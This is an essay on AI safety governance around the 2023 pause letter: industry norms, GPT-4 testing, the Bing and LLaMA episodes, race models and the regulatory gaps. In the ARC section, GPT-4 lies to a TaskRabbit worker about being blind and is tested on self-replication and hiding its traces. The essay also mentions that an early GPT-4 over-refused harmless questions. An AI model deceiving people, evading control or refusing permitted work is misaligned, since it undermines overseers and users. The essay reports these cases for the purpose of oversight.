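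In May 2021, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, made six recommendations about publication norms more broadly. It recommended that researchers disclose the possible harmful consequences of their work, and that research managers look for those consequences earlier and credit the people who find them. It also recommended that conferences and journals consider these consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

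This was reasonable advice about papers, but companies were by then publishing less. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the company's computers. Peer reviewers have no say over a product like that. Partnership on AI did not address the release of models themselves until its October 2023 guidance.

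### The joint recommendations of June 2022

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sold access to language models, came closer to a shared industry rule when they published a joint statement on 2 June 2022. The statement appears in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). The companies based it on their experience providing models through an API, but they hoped it would help any developer, including those who published their models' weights.

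The companies recommended that providers publish and enforce rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud. Providers could enforce these rules by filtering content, limiting how fast customers can send requests, watching for unusual activity or approving each application before it goes live. To reduce unintended harm, providers should evaluate their models thoroughly, minimise sources of bias in the training data, and train the models on human feedback to behave more safely. They should also document remaining weaknesses. The companies also called for diverse teams, public disclosure of lessons about safety and misuse, and decent treatment of the workers who review model output.

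Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all made statements of support, so the leading American developers had at least welcomed the same page of text. Meta did not appear among the supporters. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, praised the companies for taking a first step but called for more detailed principles and for more people outside industry to help write them.

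The recommendations needed more detail. The companies said a provider should carry out "comprehensive model evaluation", but they named no tests and no result that would count as failing. They did not mention dangerous capabilities, outside audits or protecting the weights from theft. They expected the recommendations to "change significantly over time", which was fair for such a new business. When the open letter appeared nine months later, the same page was still the closest thing the industry had to a shared text.

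### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best-documented example of what a careful company did. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months before release on safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes, and had already begun some safety tests on earlier versions.

In August 2022 OpenAI started recruiting more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They tried to get harmful results out of early versions of the model, OpenAI adjusted it, and further rounds of testing followed. OpenAI admitted that its choice of testers was skewed towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected which risks they looked for.

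The testers found that GPT-4 could save someone several hours of research on weapons by gathering public but obscure information. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and many of its answers were too vague or too inaccurate to use. It could write a convincing phishing email if someone gave it background on the target, but it was poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. One tester connected it to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool and gave it a harmless leukaemia drug as a starting point, and it found related compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one and received it at home, even though the supplier had asked for a laboratory address.

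OpenAI then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Contractors ranked sample answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and OpenAI used those predictions as a reward in further training. For finer control, OpenAI used a copy of GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric, which distinguished proper refusals, evasive refusals, and answers containing forbidden material. The grading also rewarded the model for answering harmless questions, because an early version had refused too many of them.

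By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Users could still get around the refusals, and OpenAI acknowledged that the underlying capabilities "remain latent" after this kind of training. The safeguards therefore made OpenAI's service harder to misuse but offered much less protection against someone who had stolen the weights and could retrain the model.

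### What the Alignment Research Center could and could not test

The most novel test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 to find out whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. A developer might not be able to switch off a model that could do both.

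ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether such a program, running on a rented cloud server with a small amount of money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. It tested parts of this separately by having the model attempt a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make high-level plans, hide its traces on the server it was using, and hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

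In one of those attempts, which became famous, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. The exchange is unsettling, but telling a plausible lie in one conversation requires far less ability than running a server, paying for it and avoiding shutdown.

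ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it. Nothing known from the model's later use suggests they were wrong, but the test was weaker than the conclusion suggests. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), which might have improved its performance. It also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI disclosed both limits and wrote that ARC would need to fix them before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but it released the model anyway.

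ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR, which denied having audited GPT-4. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve. A non-disclosure agreement covered it, so the testers had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside OpenAI what they found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release the model. Barnes, who led the team, hoped in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that someone would check potentially dangerous systems before developers built them, and certainly before they released them. OpenAI only began recruiting outside experts in the month it finished training GPT-4.

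### The forecast, and who could have stopped the release

OpenAI also worried that GPT-4 would speed up the race between developers, which would lower safety standards and leave less time to prepare. It recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the timing, publicity and sale of the model would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching the model more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce the risk. OpenAI published these predictions in the system card on the day it released GPT-4.

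The open letter, dated eight days later, called for a pause of the same length, but in training rather than release. OpenAI's own forecasters thought a six-month delay would help, so the idea is hard to dismiss as fringe. There are still reasons to doubt that the delay was worth it. OpenAI did not give the size of the predicted effect, it called the forecasting method experimental, and it wanted to learn from how people used the model, which it could not do while keeping the model private. It did not explain how it had weighed these reasons against the forecast.

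The outside experts could report dangers but not veto the launch, and OpenAI stated in the acknowledgements that their participation did not mean they endorsed its plans. No regulator had to approve the model. Only OpenAI's management and, above it, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company could stop the launch. The board could replace the chief executive, and briefly did so in November 2023. But it could only stop launches it knew about, and former director Helen Toner testified in 2026 that it had learned of ChatGPT's release from social media, as reported in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

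OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint safety board to review systems before release. On paper this was the closest thing to a checkpoint, but Microsoft apparently bypassed it. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account in court the following month, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Microsoft had given a milder account in 2023, when a spokesperson said the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early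 testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Both accounts can be true if the test began with older models and later moved to GPT-4.

### Bing

Microsoft also gave members of the public access to an early version of GPT-4 before the model's six months of preparation were over. In February 2023, the company opened a preview of a new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot that ran partly on GPT-4, as Microsoft (2023) later explained. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that people using the preview had been talking to an early version of the model for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. They had started using it before OpenAI's internal adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March.

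The preview went badly in places. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, the chatbot produced messages calling itself Sydney, professing love for him and claiming that he was unhappily married. Users in India had apparently had trouble with the chatbot months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the product was unfinished (International Business Times, *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*). Microsoft found that the chatbot went wrong in long conversations, and limited users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day.

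Because the model ran on Microsoft's own computers, the company could impose that limit on every user at once, and could also have switched the chatbot off. The public found the fault that testers should have caught, but it mostly just embarrassed Microsoft.

### LLaMA

Meta had no such control over LLaMA, a family of language models it announced on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights, and Meta reported that even the version with 13 billion beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta had tested the models for bias, toxic output and false statements. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that banned commercial use.

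About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them, and within days hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In mid-March a group at Stanford turned the smallest LLaMA into a capable chatbot for less than $600.

Many researchers welcomed access to LLaMA, which was considerably weaker than GPT-4, and no disaster followed. But if someone had found a dangerous ability in LLaMA in April, Meta could not have recalled the model, limited conversations or banned a user. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, so it could at least have stopped before the next one. Meta reviewed applications for LLaMA case by case, which was a weak safeguard because anyone it approved could copy the file, and no shared rule required anything stronger.

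### Company practice and the five questions

Companies did more than the published texts required when building models. OpenAI removed some erotic text from GPT-4's data before training and compared versions of the model during training. The joint recommendations also touched on training data and human feedback. But most of OpenAI's documented safety work came after the main training run.

No company had set a point at which it had to stop developing a model. OpenAI's charter included a commitment to stop competing, but this depended on a rival's progress, not on the danger of OpenAI's own models. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI recommended that developers have assurance of sufficient safety above "a safety critical threshold", but it did not define the threshold or the assurance. Companies first tried to define them in the safety frameworks that began to appear in September 2023.

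There was limited outside checking. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on GPT-4 that it was "committed to independent auditing". It gave outsiders more access than the law required, but it chose them and decided what to do with their findings.

The developers' own commitments were voluntary, and the enforceable agreements in these episodes mostly bound other people. ARC had to keep its findings confidential, LLaMA's users could not use the model commercially, and OpenAI's customers had to follow its usage policies.

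The joint recommendations came from OpenAI in the United States, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel. No Chinese developer took part. Agreement on the text did little to make companies act alike. Microsoft had publicly welcomed the recommendations eight months before it launched the Bing chatbot, and nobody could show that the launch violated them, because the companies had never said how much evaluation was enough.

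## What was missing in March 2023, and why

A shared safety protocol would have needed at least seven things that nobody had put in place for general-purpose models by March 2023:

- an agreed threshold of danger at which a developer must stop or add safeguards
- a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release
- auditors with a right of access and the standing to fail a model
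- security rules to protect model weights from theft
- a system for reporting accidents, misuse and near misses
- a regulator with a remit over model development
- an official channel through which rival states could discuss dangerous models

Writers on AI policy have offered many explanations for these gaps, most of which fit some gaps much better than others. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, treats the barriers to effective governance as a research topic. It also notes that the organised literature had more on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals, so even a willing company or minister would have found few texts ready to adopt.

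### Competition between developers

The best-developed explanation is that a careful company loses to a hasty one. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

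A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n identical teams that happens 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, at

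s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if µ is at least as large as en.

Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1 therefore settle at s = 0.5, a 50% chance of disaster. With five, the chance is 80%. If enmity drops to 0.5, a pair of teams takes every precaution, while a group of five runs a 60% chance of disaster. The inputs were chosen for convenience, so the direction of the results matters more than their size.

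Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. For the two bitter rivals, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also knows the other's. When everyone can see the ranking, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost none. This complicates the case for making AI companies more open.

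Not all newer models give the same result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In their model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results may be compatible. In a single short race for the prize, seeing a close rival is a reason to gamble, whereas in a long race a firm presumably needs to see its rival holding back to keep doing so itself.

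In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, studied the problem as a choice between being careful and rushing. The table below illustrates this choice with invented profits, in arbitrary units, for one company whose rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 10 | 2 |
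| **Company rushes** | 12 | 4 |

Rushing earns a company 12 instead of 10 if its rival is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival rushes. Both companies therefore rush and get 4 each, although each would have got 10 if both had been careful.

Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let p be the probability that the rival will be careful. Being careful is the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

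where a and b are the figures in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row. Here being careful is worth 8p + 2 and rushing is worth 8p + 4. Rushing wins by 2 however much the companies trust each other.

Now suppose customers leave a company that rushes when its rival is careful, which cuts the 12 to 9. Rushing is then worth 5p + 4, and being careful is better if p is above two thirds. The outcome depends on trust, so an auditor who could confirm that the rival was testing its models would be valuable to both companies. If a regulator instead imposes a fine of 3 on any company that rushes, the bottom row becomes 9 and 1, rushing is worth 8p + 1, and being careful is better whatever the rival does.

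The same analysis lists five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone rushes. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually cut safety to get there first. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers penalize them for unsafe products. In 2019 these pressures were weak for AI. Buyers could not judge a model's safety, much of the harm would fall on people who were not customers, and a company liable for a catastrophe can pay only as much as it can afford.

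Industry bodies sometimes provide the missing pressure. The US nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The chemical industry has a programme, Responsible Care, which people generally consider less successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear body may do better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. In 2023, AI companies had neither an industry body to inspect them nor a regulator to monitor such a body.

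Some of what companies did before the letter fits this picture, such as Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in Bing. But OpenAI delayed its release of the model for six months, which a company in an all-out race would probably not have done. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also point out that companies have more reason to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly than when they do so only once.

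Developers had too little reason to secure their models' weights, because a company considers its own loss from a theft and not what criminals might do to other people with a stolen model. Competition doesn't explain this, since a race should make a developer guard its weights more closely from rivals. Companies also differ in how much they lose from a theft. Meta, for example, earned its money from advertising and chose to share LLaMA's weights with researchers.

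There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

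The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Being behind seemed to have a similar effect, though the statistical support was weaker.

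These results suggest that one company's haste can spread to others. They do not show that competition causes haste, because there was no comparison group without a rival. The players also risked only their own winnings. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the same assumption in an earlier race model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster hurts everyone.

### Tests that could not show a model was safe

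Even companies that trusted each other would have had trouble deciding what to promise. Setting a threshold for danger requires a way to measure danger, and the methods available in 2023 measured it poorly.

Thirteen months before the letter, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They collected examples of abilities that improved suddenly as models grew, as GPT-4's did on Hindsight Neglect. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On a broad test of knowledge, small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30%, little better than guessing, but the full model scored 60%. The researchers compared a model's overall performance to seasonal averages,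 which are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

A developer that had tested only the smaller versions of GPT-3 would have had no warning that the largest version could do arithmetic. Arithmetic is harmless, but a harmful skill could appear in the same way.

A second difficulty is that people can ask a language model anything. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that developers may release a model without knowing most of what it can do.

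A test can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot easily prove that it lacks one. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one prompt in 100,000. Testers who try 10,000 random prompts have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million people then send one prompt each, about ten will get a harmful answer. Skilled testers do much better by choosing their prompts, but they have to guess where to look.

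All this explains well why there were no thresholds based on what a model can do. It doesn't explain well why there were no thresholds at all, since developers could measure computation and the Future of Life Institute suggested using it within days of publishing the letter. It also doesn't excuse the lack of incident reporting, because reporting accidents after release matters more if earlier tests miss dangers.

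Poor measurement also makes competition worse. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players contribute money to avert a climate catastrophe. When they don't know how much will be enough, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know where the danger begins has less reason to believe that its rivals will stop before they reach it. Meanwhile, Ganguli and colleagues argued that reliable forecasts of overall performance attract investment in large models by making it less risky. Companies could therefore predict a model's overall performance better than what it would do once released.

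### Laws about uses, and lobbying in Brussels

The EU's draft AI Act was the most likely source of a legal duty to test models before release, but the Commission had designed it around particular uses of AI, so models with no fixed use mostly fell outside it. This may be partly because companies lobbied to keep such models out.

The business associations Bitkom and BusinessEurope both criticised the Council's 2022 attempt to bring general-purpose systems into the AI Act. The digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, more than 50% above the level four years earlier, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. These figures cover digital policy as a whole, so they don't measure the effort that went into lobbying on the AI Act.

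The order of events suggests that lobbying was not the main cause of the gap in March 2023. The Commission had chosen its approach by April 2021. Industry groups then defended it against governments that wanted to extend the law, and at first they lost the argument in the Council. Chatham House says France and Germany weakened the Act's requirements for these models after the letter was published, citing competitiveness. Before the letter, lobbying had probably affected the details and the delay more than the basic design.

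Regulating AI by its uses explains well why two of the pieces were missing, the duty to test and the regulator for model development. Officials who check products look at what a company puts on the market, so they had no obvious reason to visit a data centre where a model was still in training. Even the Council's stricter text exempted research and development.

### The time a standard takes

Formal technical standards might have supplied what the law lacked. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued for using international standards to coordinate AI research and development. In the Future of Humanity Institute's published summary, he wrote that standards could build trust between competing laboratories and between countries. They could also let laboratories share information about threats without encouraging a race.

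However, a standard usually takes about three years to go from first proposal to publication, according to ISO. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 less than three years before the letter, so a standard begun that day would have been nearing completion around the time GPT-4 replaced it.

But slowness cannot be the whole explanation, because the ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk came out before the letter and still left each organisation to set its own criteria. According to Cihon, international work on AI standards had focused on market efficiency and ethical concerns. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated his description five years later, and added that people who call for safety standards for frontier models often don't make clear what type they want.

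Committees tend to write standards that someone will use in a sale. A hospital buying diagnostic software wants proof that it works, and so does the hospital's insurer. In 2023 hardly any customer was asking how a developer protected its model weights or what would make it stop a training run, so committees had little reason to write standards on either subject.

### Governments without staff or access

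Someone in government would have had to check developers' claims. Chatham House reports that regulators still mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models, cannot hire enough technical staff, and cannot compel wholesale disclosure of training data or test results. They depend on what developers tell them or voluntarily show them.

No AI safety institute existed in March 2023. Britain founded the first one later that year and committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimated is less than a major laboratory spends in a week. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that a regulator that cannot assess a system's risk may be far too strict or far too lenient. They added that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily, which gives governments a reason to set weaker rules than other countries.

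Lack of expertise largely explains why no public auditor could examine GPT-4. Governments had few specialists in large language models partly because no law gave them anything to do. But several of the missing measures needed little expertise. Officials can receive reports of stolen model weights, or keep a list of the largest training runs, without understanding neural networks. China already kept a register of recommendation algorithms.

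### Rival states and weak institutions

The United States and China had no official channel for discussing dangerous AI models, and rivalry is the obvious explanation. According to Chatham House, each side has its own reason to resist an enforceable agreement. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it gains little from international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

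International bodies were poorly placed to help. The UN generally cannot override a state's wishes on technology, and it works by consensus, so it tends to produce texts that nobody strongly objects to. In October 2023, a few months after the letter, UN members voted on a non-binding resolution that stressed the need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons. Nabil reports in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and that eight abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey. The resolution passed, but major military powers that would not support a statement of concern about weapons were unlikely to accept inspections of commercial software.

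Altman and others have proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nabil doubts that the comparison works. Nuclear programmes depend on rare materials, large plants and secret knowledge, and a handful of states run most of them. AI developers are mostly private and depend more on data and algorithms, which are easier to obtain. Governments also agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, while experts still argue about whether advanced AI threatens humanity. Nabil is right about the disagreement, but he may overstate how easy the inputs are to get, at least for models like GPT-4. These need thousands of specialised chips in one place, which an inspector could find.

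The leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were subject to American law, so Congress could have required them to report incidents or protect their model weights. Opponents could cite China's progress as an argument against strict rules, but rivalry with China does not explain why the United States had no rules for its own companies.

### Disagreement over which harms matter

Rule-makers disagreed about which dangers to address first, and so did researchers. European and Chinese officials had written their rules to address different harms, and critics such as Gebru and Bender thought the letter focused on the wrong ones.

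Nabil argues that autonomous weapons, surveillance and unequal access to AI are such different problems that a single agency would handle them badly. Someone who accepts this could reasonably oppose a general AI regulator without opposing regulation. The dispute over priorities also helps explain why nobody had agreed on a threshold of danger, since people have to agree on which danger they mean before they can set a threshold for it.

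Disagreement about risks does much less to explain the lack of auditors and incident reports. Researchers worried about racial bias and those worried about biological weapons both need access to the model, and both would learn from a record of what had gone wrong elsewhere. Gebru's side of the argument had been asking for more openness for years. If disagreement had been the main obstacle, these measures should have come first.

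### Antitrust law

Another suggestion is that companies feared prosecution if they agreed on common rules. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude at their customers' expense, for example by fixing prices, and an agreement to be careful can look to outsiders like an agreement not to compete. Askell and colleagues note that companies in a price war would also all be better off if they cooperated, but the public benefits when they don't. A race to cut safety testing harms both the companies and the public, and the companies can stop it while still competing in research.

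There is little evidence that fear of antitrust law held anyone back before the letter. Rival companies had written and endorsed the joint recommendations of 2022. An agreement to stop training larger models for six months would have carried more legal risk, because rivals would have been jointly delaying new products. Antitrust law may help explain why companies had no common stopping point, but it can't explain why there was no public rule, since companies that obey a law are not colluding.

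### Matching the explanations to the gaps

The table pairs each missing piece with the explanation that fits it best and with the main alternative.

| Missing piece | Best explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed danger thresholds | Nobody could measure dangerous capabilities reliably | Each company preferred to set its own limit |
| Duty to test before release | Legislators were regulating uses | Companies lobbied against wider coverage |
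| Auditors with access and standing | Companies kept their methods secret from rivals | Governments had no staff to do the work |
| Security rules for weights | A company bears only part of the harm from a theft | Researchers disagreed about whether to share weights |
| Incident reporting | The company that reports pays the cost and others benefit | Few serious incidents had occurred |
| Regulator for model development | Product law starts at the point of sale | Officials disagreed about which harms to regulate |
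| Channel between rival states | Rivalry and distrust | Diplomats had not yet noticed the subject |

Later events help decide between some of these pairs. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies now say when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. Measurement was evidently good enough for a company to set its own threshold. Getting every company to set the same one is a coordination problem that better tests alone will not solve.

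The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that the United States and China agreed in 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They were still rivals, so rivalry alone cannot have ruled out talks three years earlier. Inattention probably mattered more than people usually allow. ChatGPT was less than four months old when the letter appeared, and Chatham House found that diplomats were still largely unaware of AI's implications even in 2026. Inattention might also explain much of the rest of the table, though not the failure to act once ministers had started paying attention.

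### The causes that persisted into 2026

Mengesha argues that developers still invest too little in coordination, for reasons close to those in the payoff example. A company that slows down or keeps emergency capacity in reserve bears the whole cost, while the benefit is spread across society. Companies also benefit from keeping their policies vague, because a company that says exactly what it will do when a model crosses a threshold has less flexibility in dealing with regulators and competitors. It may also set the threshold too low, so that false alarms damage its credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, or too high, so that harm builds up before anyone acts.

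Companies have written safety frameworks since 2023, but these mostly govern each company's own decisions. Mengesha finds that developers have no agreed way to escalate a warning from one organisation to another and no common terms for failures that cross between fields, such as a cyberattack that disables the safeguards in a biology laboratory. Developers also don't know how their rivals would respond in an emergency. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That is understandable if a company fears being the only careful one, but it means one developer's haste could lead another to weaken its safeguards, much as players in the race experiment followed their opponents.

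Mengesha's remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts. It might reward good plans with access to public computing power, and a company that ignored its own plan could forfeit a bond. Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans they have no intention of carrying out. Without the bond or something like it, they could ignore those plans without penalty, as they could with earlier voluntary promises.

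Governments have gained some capacity since 2023, but in October 2026 Britain was still considering how to use legislation to require reports of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). People also still disagree about which harms matter. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official complains that a UN Security Council briefing on AI left out its effects on work and inequality. The same article supports a call by more than 20 countries for common safety protocols, independent evaluations and risk assessments before release, which closely resemble the requests in the 2023 letter.

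Chatham House considers binding coordination between states difficult or even impossible under current conditions. Its researchers think a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. Mengesha also considers a global agreement unrealistic for now but rejects waiting for a disaster, because a fast-moving crisis would leave institutions no time to learn. He would begin with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries, or groups of companies, and connect them later.

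Starting with a few countries makes sense when one country's law can reach most of the leading developers, as American law could in 2023. It would do less about developers in countries that didn't join. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but accepts that this will need the support of both the United States and China.

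## Proposals made in 2023 to fill the gap

Within seven months of the open letter, researchers, companies and campaigners had published plans for most of the missing pieces. They disagreed mainly about who should act. Some wanted companies to improve their own practices immediately, some wanted national laws, and some wanted an international body with power over the largest training runs. Many people worked on several of these plans, which may be why they fit together fairly well. For example, a licensing authority could use company tests as evidence, and an international body could inspect national licensing systems.

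### Fifty practices for AI companies

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, started by asking what experts already agreed on. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied. About half of the respondents worked for AI developers, and most of the others for universities, think tanks or nonprofit groups. They rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree that developers should do it) to 2 (strongly agree).

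On average, 85.2% of respondents supported a practice and 4.6% opposed it. Support reached 98% for seven practices: dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessment before release, third-party audits of models, red-teaming, safety restrictions on use, monitoring of released systems, and internal review of research before publication. Pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities also had strong support, with a mean score of 1.6. Company staff supported pausing less than other respondents did (1.4 against 1.9), but with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

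Support was weakest for practices that would require developers to share their plans. Notifying other developers before deploying a powerful model was the only practice that lacked majority support, with about 42% agreeing. Notifying a government before deployment had an average score of 0.9 overall but 0.5 among company staff.

The high scores show less agreement than they appear to, because almost anyone can agree that a company should commission an audit if the proposal doesn't specify who the auditor is or what happens when a model fails. Schuett and colleagues suspected this themselves. They also chose the experts, probably favouring people they knew, and invited few from fields such as aviation or nuclear safety. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that nobody knew what a safety protocol should contain. Respondents also thought developers should have a chief risk officer,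 a risk committee on the board and an internal audit team, but the researchers found no public evidence that the leading companies had any of these.

### Testing for extreme risks

Dangerous-capability evaluations had almost unanimous support, but few such tests existed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published the same month, described how a developer could base its decisions on these evaluations. It defined extreme risks as those on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

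"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed pairing evaluations of dangerous capabilities with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of its local computer system and sustains itself elsewhere. The paper suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user had access to it or that the model itself pursued harmful goals.

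The tests would run through the whole life of a model:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller and earlier models for warning signs and tries to forecast what the new one will do.
2. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying enough, it pauses, looks for the cause, and changes its methods or settles for a weaker model.
3. Before release, its own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model. The developer then decides whether to release it and with what safeguards.
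4. After release, it widens access gradually, watches how people use the model, and tests again after significant updates.

OpenAI had recruited outside experts for GPT-4 only as training finished, so starting before training would have been a real change. Shevlane and colleagues added that under mature rules a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator. But they did not say how bad a result had to be before a developer should stop.

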